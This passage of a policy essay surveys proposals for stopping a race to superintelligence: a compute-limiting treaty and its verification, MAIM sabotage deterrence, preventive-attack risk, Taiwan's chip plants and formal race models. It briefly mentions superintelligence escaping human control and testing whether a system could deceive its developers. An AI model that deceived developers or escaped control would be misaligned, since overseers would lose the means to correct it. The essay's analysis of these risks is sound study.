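These limits would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could continue to use existing models. The treaty would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence by other means, such as better algorithms. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose some of AI's benefits and the United States would lose its technological lead, and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

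### How verification would work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which released the report, says it covers five families of possible agreements. Ideally, a state could prove its compliance without revealing its most important secrets, but inspections that prove compliance often expose other information that a rival could use. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this problem as a main reason arms control is rare.

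Verification is easier if inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from ordinary business, and if a country's economy and armed forces don't depend on that activity. Neither is true of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman think both would be true of a superintelligence project, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody relies on superintelligence yet. Their first reason is questionable while companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, since inspectors would have to find each data centre and then look inside to see what it was being used for.

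Verification would start with counting chips. Under the draft treaty, authorities would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. Existing chips would be harder to find, so officials would combine company reports and supply records with intelligence, data on electricity use and whistleblower tips. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier.

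The authorities would then decide which chips to watch. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends excluding as many chips as possible that couldn't support a large training run, such as those in personal computers. The draft treaty would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would visit the remaining data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency already puts tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and inspectors could seal computing equipment in a similar way.

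Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for by counting them. The same hardware can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, so inspectors would also need activity logs and training records. Future chips might supply some of this evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could confirm how much computing and data went into a training run and how large the resulting model was. If this hardware accounted for nearly all the work in a data centre, inspectors could infer that no large secret run had taken place there. They could not use this method to check data centres without such hardware.

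All of this measures the size of a training run, which is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart use it because nobody understands AI well enough to define dangerous systems directly. Restrictions on research would be even harder to check, because researchers don't need a dedicated building to develop a new algorithm. To enforce them, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

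Much of the equipment needed to verify an AI agreement isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) proposes six layers of verification but concludes that the technology needs significant progress before states could rely on it. Until tamper-resistant monitoring devices exist, the draft treaty would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which a state with secrets would want to avoid. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools could make rules credible without exposing those secrets. His team's 2025 report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to it. Governments could still begin with what they can already do, such as tracking chip sales and watching for large construction projects.

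### Cheating and better algorithms

A few hundred chips would be fairly easy to hide. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the treaty's upper limit. But 250, worth around $8 million, would take three months and could fit in an ordinary building. With today's methods, a run that size would not come close to producing superintelligence, and a project large enough to do so would be much harder to hide.

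The more likely a country thinks it is that a rival will build superintelligence, the more reliable inspections have to be to reassure it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that China will do so, and needs to get that below 10 percent. If inspections never raised false alarms and would catch a secret project 56 percent of the time, a clean result would bring the estimate just below 10 percent. If the initial estimate were 50 percent, inspections would need to catch a secret project 89 percent of the time. Three methods that each had an even chance of catching a violation would together catch 87.5 percent of violations, provided that they failed independently. But a careful cheater would try to defeat all three, so the true figure would be lower.

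These numbers help explain why the two camps disagree about treaties. Aschenbrenner starts with little trust and thinks a lead of months could be decisive, so he needs inspections that are very reliable and very quick. Katzke and Futerman expect rational governments to see that cheating would restart a race nobody wants, and they think trust would grow as each side watched the other comply.

A delay and a halt would also limit cheating in different ways. Under a delay like Plan A, legal projects could stay ahead of a small secret one, but everyone would be closer to superintelligence if the agreement collapsed. The draft treaty would stop development much earlier, so a cheater would have further to go but no legal competitor ahead of it.

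Better algorithms threaten both kinds of agreement. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The hidden cluster of 250 chips would then matter much more. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such progress, or a way to spread one training run over many sites, could make control harder. Scher and colleagues would allow the parties to change the limits, and would restrict research to slow progress in algorithms.

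Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on computing can work indefinitely. If they are right, an agreement would only gain time, and its value would depend on whether researchers used that time to solve alignment. A healthy lead is supposed to provide that time too, but an agreement would not require one state to outrun the others first.

### States that stay outside

Whoever ignores a pause could benefit from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. When many actors can build something dangerous, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem that Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse".

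Most supporters of restraint therefore want an agreement rather than a voluntary pause by one country. AI Frontiers proposes that officials and technical experts from the United States and China begin with talks about the dangers of superintelligence and ways to verify restraint. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow if the two leading powers agree. States that joined could receive security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, while those that refused could face sanctions and lose their supply of chips. This expectation is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but a country that could make its own would be much harder to persuade.

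### Who polices the agreement

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement might need little enforcement, because rational states would not want to break it and would know that doing so might start a war. Such an agreement works best between two governments that share the same fears, and offers less protection against a reckless leader or a small group with powerful hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe enforcement would have to be very strong and respond even to small violations, but they find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed.

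A coalition with those powers would be a single security order. It would know where the world's advanced chips are, question scientists about their work, and stop projects in countries that have little say in its decisions. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the current course creates more.

Unlike a dominant state, their coalition would police superintelligence without possessing it. The United States and China would each conduct their own inspections, so neither would have to trust the other's account. But other countries could do little if the two later agreed to relax the rules for themselves, and if the two fell out, each would know the locations of the other's data centres.

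## The case for deterrence between rivals

Two states that can't agree on a treaty might still use threats of sabotage to stop each other from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would stand by while a rival gained the means to dominate it. An American attempt to get far ahead would therefore defeat itself, because China and Russia would have more reason to sabotage it as it came closer to success. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

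### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as the closest comparison. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

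A state sabotaging a rival's AI project might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could bomb data centres or power stations, and eventually attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are already exposed to such attacks, and that governments should keep them exposed. They want states to say which projects they would treat as threats, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them. A state could threaten sabotage to get those inspections. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a forum post defending the strategy, suggests that an AI system could examine a developer's code and report only whether the code complies, which would protect the developer's other secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect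 deterrence to hold for some years, until states can replace it with a verified agreement.

Deterrence is only one of the strategy's three parts, because it doesn't work on everyone. A terrorist group that used a stolen model to design a virus would have no data centre to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add non-proliferation, under which governments would track advanced chips, protect models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. The third part is competitiveness, under which states would keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and would make more of their own chips. The strategy is meant to prevent a bid for dominance while allowing ordinary rivalry between the United States and China.

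### Whether rivals could make the threat work

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI companies is lax. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had already warned that developers might learn to spread training across many sites. Even a spy who found the right data centre would have to judge how dangerous the AI inside it was. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later helped draft its treaty, notes in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but might need inspections to know when to threaten it. Good espionage could give them that information without inspections, but only for projects big enough to notice.

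The threat also needs a threshold that both sides recognise. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could approach superintelligence in steps each too small for China to risk a war over. Hendrycks proposes to set the threshold at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks that is dangerously late, because such a system might be very close to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

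Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, months or years pass between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also say the line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. The analogy is imperfect because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while AI developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do and so might cross the line by accident.

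Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. Abecassis notes that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model if someone corrupts its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He admits the sample is small.

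Delay might still be enough to prevent one state from dominating. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month setback erases its lead. The follower could also steal the leader's model, which one defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts as maiming because it narrows the gap. But neither method would prevent a loss of control. Two states that kept sabotaging and stealing from each other could reach superintelligence at the same time, with no more time to work on safety than they have now.

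### Whether the other side would back down

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that a state would give up its AI project even if it believed a rival's threat to sabotage it. The state would lose the project whether it stopped or was sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

A simple calculation shows how serious this objection is. Suppose success is worth *V* to the leader, continuing costs *c*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. Continuing is then worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *c*, and stopping is worth nothing. If *c* is 5 percent of *V*, the leader stops only when sabotage is more than 95 percent likely to succeed. If the rival would stop too, and such an agreement is worth 30 percent of *V* to the leader, that threshold falls to 65 percent, so an offer of mutual restraint makes the threat of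 sabotage much more persuasive.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and might choose slower, less alarming research methods. If it refused every demand for openness, its rivals would at least learn that it was determined to continue.

The risk of escalation is harder to dismiss. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expect that, China's threat no longer deters them. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government acting on poor intelligence would attack a project that posed no immediate danger.

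Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers an unregulated race, but a less convincing defence of making sabotage respectable, which might make more governments willing to try it. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States, although neither host country has nuclear weapons.

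Oscar Delaney later tried to quantify the dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen. They are one researcher's judgements, but even someone who shares them has reason to take MAIM seriously, because a one-in-four chance of that outcome is large for anyone planning a bid for primacy.

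### When a state would attack first

The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent a war, but a state that felt threatened enough might start one. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider how this could happen if progress towards AGI continues. They conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

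Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises a framework for how leaders would decide whether to attack a rival. They would consider how far the balance of power was about to shift, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. The danger of an attack is greatest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that change will be rapid and that the first state to have AGI will stay ahead.

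The earlier condition for an attack, that *qsD* must exceed *W*, covers the first three variables. There, *q* is the chance that the leader will dominate its rival, *s* is the chance that an attack prevents this, *D* is the harm of domination, and *W* is the cost of war. To include the fourth, let *r* be the rival's estimate of the chance that war will come anyway. If a war now would replace an equally costly war later, attacking adds only (1 − *r*)*W* to what the rival expects to lose. With the same invented numbers as before, and a war that costs 0.3*D*, the rival's best choice changes as follows:

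| Chance of war anyway | Added cost of attacking | Narrow lead (saves 0.08*D*) | Widening lead (saves 0.36*D*) | Wide lead (saves 0.10*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30*D* | Wait | Attack | Wait |
| 50% | 0.15*D* | Wait | Attack | Wait |
| 80% | 0.06*D* | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Governments that describe each other as mortal enemies therefore make an attack more likely at every stage, even if nothing changes in their laboratories.

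Nuclear weapons change the result because they make war much worse. If war would be twice as bad for the rival as being dominated, the rival attacks during the widening stage only if it thinks war is more than 82 percent likely anyway. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and the United States rejected calls for preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons or none. An attacker would also have to believe that its strike would work and that it couldn't catch up instead. These points count strongly against a missile strike on American soil, but much less against a cyberattack that China expected to keep secret. They would also count for less if AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, which is disputed.

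Burdette and Demelash compare using force to keep a monopoly with using it to prevent one, and this is the more troubling result for advocates of primacy. A state that already had AGI might have better weapons and defences, so an attack would be more likely to succeed, and with smaller losses. It would also know from experience how much the technology was worth. Aschenbrenner and others who favour an early lead mostly worry that someone will attack the leader, but the leader might also use force to keep others from catching up, even if it had taken the lead without a war.

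Leaders will act on what they believe about AI, so their advisers face a dilemma. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could create the fears that lead to an attack. But keeping quiet isn't clearly safer, because a government that first learned this in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have less time to consider alternatives to attacking.

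### Taiwan's chip plants

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States directly, by halting chip production in Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) explains that many people used to think the chip industry protected the island, because a war would disrupt supplies that China also needed. American export controls have weakened that protection, since the less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it loses if production stops.

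The United States has pushed TSMC to build plants in Arizona, and production of advanced chips began there in 2025. At that time the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which prepares them for use. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States would gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's industry before 2030. Until then, an invasion or blockade of Taiwan could hold back American AI, but afterwards it would achieve much less. China therefore has some reason to act before the new plants are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues also want more chips made in America, so their strategy would help to end American dependence on Taiwan but might make the years before then more dangerous.

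The timing is worrying because President Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that China's decision will depend mainly on politics, as it did before AI chips became important. They also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and the forces' lack of recent combat experience. Chinese leaders also may not believe that AGI is close.

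Invading Taiwan would also be a slow way to stop a superintelligence project. It would cut off new chips but leave existing American data centres running, so it would do little if the United States were only months from success. An invasion would make more sense if China expected the competition to last many years, but then China would have less reason to fear sudden domination. AI is therefore more likely to add to the other reasons for a war over Taiwan than to cause one by itself.

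### Preparing to ride out the transition

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that doesn't depend on who leads in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, each could "ride out" an attack and still respond, so neither had to fire first in a crisis for fear of losing everything.

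For AI, they recommend two kinds of preparation. The United States would make its chips, data centres and other AI infrastructure more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking them. It would also develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival with better AI could do less harm. The first lowers *s* and the second lowers *D*. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. A RAND paper from July 2026 adds that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding the disruption from AI.

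This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because sabotage deters only while it is possible. Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to survive an attack. If both countries made their AI this resilient, war would be less tempting, but neither could slow the other by force. Competition would then set the pace of AI development, and no one would gain more time to solve alignment.

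If a one-year lead in superintelligence made the leader unbeatable, sturdier data centres and better defences wouldn't protect its rival. Resilience is most useful if AI changes the balance of power gradually enough for defenders to adapt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This requires more of the two governments, but it addresses the pace of development as well as the temptation to attack.

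### How a leader could avoid an attack

A state that wants primacy must either deny its rivals a good opportunity to attack or give them less reason to. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack: protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. Retaliation is difficult if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Until a leader has a wide margin, its practical choices are to hide the project, win quickly, or reassure its rivals.

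Hiding the project would mean concealing or fortifying the world's largest data centres. Delaney thinks moving development into hardened sites would take so much time and money that China might catch up. Partial secrecy could be worse than none, because a rival that discovered the project late would have to guess how close it was to completion and might have only days to respond.

Winning quickly would shorten the period in which an attack is tempting. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. But her argument depends on openness, and a state trying to surprise its rivals would have to give up both openness and much of its time for safety work.

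Reassurance avoids both problems but is hard to make believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts it would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the systems the American military actually used had the rule, and some power to respond if they didn't. Keeping more of that power would let China trust the United States more, but it would also reduce American primacy.

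## Whether competition makes developers less careful

The case for an early lead and the case for mutual restraint both assume that developers take less care when a rival is close behind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI, in its Charter, said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". But competition could also make developers more careful, since customers avoid unreliable products and a disaster could ruin the company that caused it. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to find out when the pressure to hurry outweighs these incentives.

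### A race between unequal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an influential early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

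| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that believes superintelligence would let a rival dominate it has high enmity in this sense, even if the two were on good terms before.

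Taking fewer precautions makes a team more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

### A small lead and a large one

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and A is ahead of B by Δ. B values its own success at 1 and A's success at 1 − *e*. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about *s* − Δ to B, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because A's AI succeeds with probability *s*. B prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level A can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*, or the maximum of 1 if Δ/*e* is larger.

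For example, let A have a capability of 1.2. If B has 1.1, A's lead is 0.1. If B has 0.4, A's lead is 0.8. The results are as follows:

| Enmity | A leads by 0.1 | A leads by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety 0.1, disaster 90% | Safety 0.8, disaster 20% |
| 0.5 | Safety 0.2, disaster 80% | Safety 1, no disaster |

A, the better team, wins in all four cases, so the danger comes from what it has to do to stay ahead rather than from a reckless underdog winning. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead.

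In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on its lead divided by enmity, so a state's bid for dominance could cancel its own safety benefit. If the state doubles its lead but also makes its rival twice as afraid of losing, its safety level stays the same. For example, a lead of 0.4 with enmity of 0.5 gives the same 20 percent chance of disaster as a lead of 0.8 with enmity of 1. The teams also start with their capabilities already set, so these figures leave out the risks that a real state would take to build its lead.

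### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, but when it is small, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. They then consider *n* teams under three conditions.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, all the teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and making that win less safe lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

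If each team knows only its own capability, the same reasoning implies that more capable teams will be more careful, because they expect to win even if they take precautions, while weaker teams take more risks to improve their chances. If every team knows every other team's capability, the level of safety depends only on the gap between the top two, as in the example.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
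|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) |
| Only their own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

No safety level can exceed 1, and the formulas for disaster apply only while *µ* is too small for any team to reach that limit. Armstrong and colleagues give separate formulas for larger values. Using whichever formula applies, the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.5 is:

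| Race | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes winning more valuable. More teams usually raise it too, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its victory unsafe, and because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high *µ*). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If *µ* is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

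Knowledge raises the risk because a team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones start taking risks to catch up. Once they also know their rivals' capabilities, a close race pushes the leader to drop its precautions. Knowing rivals' capabilities doesn't always add to the risk, as the row for lower enmity shows, because some teams learn that they are too far behind for cutting corners to help.

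Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, which seems to favour a national project or Amodei's coalition of democracies. But a merger can change enmity as well as the number of teams. With *µ* still at 1.5 and everyone's capability known, five commercial rivals with enmity of 0.5 have a 54 percent chance of disaster. Merging them into two hostile national projects with enmity of 1 would reduce that chance only to 52 percent.

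The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to race better. The model therefore doesn't show that states should refuse inspections or keep their progress secret. Inspections under a treaty would serve a different purpose by telling each side whether the other was keeping its promise. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. A leader would also find it hard to use secrecy selectively. If it revealed its lead only when the lead was wide, its rivals would take silence as a sign that they were close.

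### How much luck there is in the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 2, and 88 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

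More decisive races are usually more dangerous. A slightly higher score improves a state's chances more, so the state gains more by cutting corners. In one set of simulations, letting states know each other's capabilities raised the risk when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6 and lowered it below that. In less decisive races, luck matters more, so a leader gives up less safety to protect a small lead, and a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks.

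Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive in early research and more decisive near the end. If so, openness about capabilities would help most while superintelligence is distant and could become harmful as it gets close. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, though, and the model assumes that both states know it. Leaders' beliefs about *m* may matter more than its true value. A government convinced that a few months' lead will decide the race has reason to cut corners on safety even if it is mistaken, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid progress.

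The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his missile production, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a state can race to catch up with a rival that is actually behind, but it is weak evidence about safety, since a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

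Another of their results counts more strongly against primacy. If the eventual loser's systems can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because neither can prevent the disaster alone. This seems to describe AI better than a race in which only the winner's system is dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile, waits until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a wider gap between the two states raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A plausible reason is that a desperate laggard would rather deploy a risky system than accept defeat, in which case the leader's own caution wouldn't protect anyone from that system.

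### Short races and long ones

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how careful and careless behaviour spread when teams copy whichever competitors are doing well. Careless teams work faster and save the cost of precautions, but they may lose everything in a disaster. Which behaviour spreads depends on how far the teams are from building advanced AI.

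In a short race, the final prize matters much more than anything a team earns along the way. Suppose careless teams work *v* times as fast as careful ones, and carelessness has a chance *p* of ending in disaster. Two careful teams each expect half the prize. Two careless teams finish sooner but risk disaster, so over the same period each expects *v*(1 − *p*)/2 times the prize. Both teams do better by both being careful than by both being careless when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the chance of disaster must be above 33 percent for this to hold.

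Carelessness can still spread above that threshold, because a careful team gets nothing when it meets a careless one. If each team meets one team of each type, a careful team earns ½ in total, while a careless team earns *v*(1 − *p*) + *v*(1 − *p*)/2. Caution spreads only if the chance of disaster, *p*, is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78 percent in the same example. With five teams in the race instead of two, this threshold rises to 94 percent. If the chance of disaster is between 33 percent and the higher threshold, everyone would do better if all were careful, but carelessness still spreads. Han and colleagues think rewards or penalties are needed in this range.

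When *p* is below 33 percent, careless teams do better even as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then hold back useful innovation. But they assume that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. That may be reasonable for a faulty product, but not for a superintelligence that escapes human control, so the warning doesn't apply to the race for a decisive lead.

In a long race, a team can start carefully and then copy whatever its competitor did in the previous round, so a careless competitor can exploit it only once. In a short race, losing one round can mean losing the prize. In simulations with a 75 percent chance of disaster, careless teams made up 81 percent of the population in a short race but only 13 and 20 percent in two long ones. If AI companies behave like this, their informal restraint may last for years and then fail as superintelligence approaches,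 when it matters most. Han and colleagues add that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions.

### What the models leave out

All three models assume that developers know how dangerous their systems are. In the 2013 model, a team that accepts a 30 percent chance of disaster knows that the chance is 30 percent. Real developers disagree widely about the risk, so the fastest may be the most optimistic rather than the most ruthless. A wider lead wouldn't make such a developer more careful, because it already thinks it is being careful enough.

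The models also count precautions only as a disadvantage, although some precautions help a developer compete. An AI system that does what its users ask is safer in some ways and sells better. Competition probably encourages such precautions, but it is more likely to discourage those that protect people who don't use the system or guard against rare disasters, such as delaying a useful system to test whether it could deceive its developers.

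The three models also leave out preventive attacks and what the winner does with its power. Armstrong and colleagues give a team the full payoff for winning safely, whether it then shares the benefits or rules everyone else by force. Their results are about accidents, so they can support only part of the case for primacy.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much rivalry speeds up the last stage of AI development, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's estimate, three competing companies would finish this stage in 18 months. If all three had to follow the same limit on the share of computing they use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent because safety researchers would have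 more time to learn.

Competing companies hurry in Gan's model because each wants the prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger it creates. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit; if it is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent. Gan calls these numbers illustrative. The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore can't show that real companies are racing, but it explains how rational companies could end up in such a dangerous position even though each could lose everything.

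Gan also finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common limit, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with the result that knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind still wants to stay ahead, which having to share its methods would make impossible. Gan admits that real publication is slower and less complete than this, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

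Han and colleagues mention another omission, the smaller accidents that might happen before anyone finishes the race. In 2026, such accidents twice led OpenAI to stop training.

### What the companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that companies might want to slow down only if their rivals did the same. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

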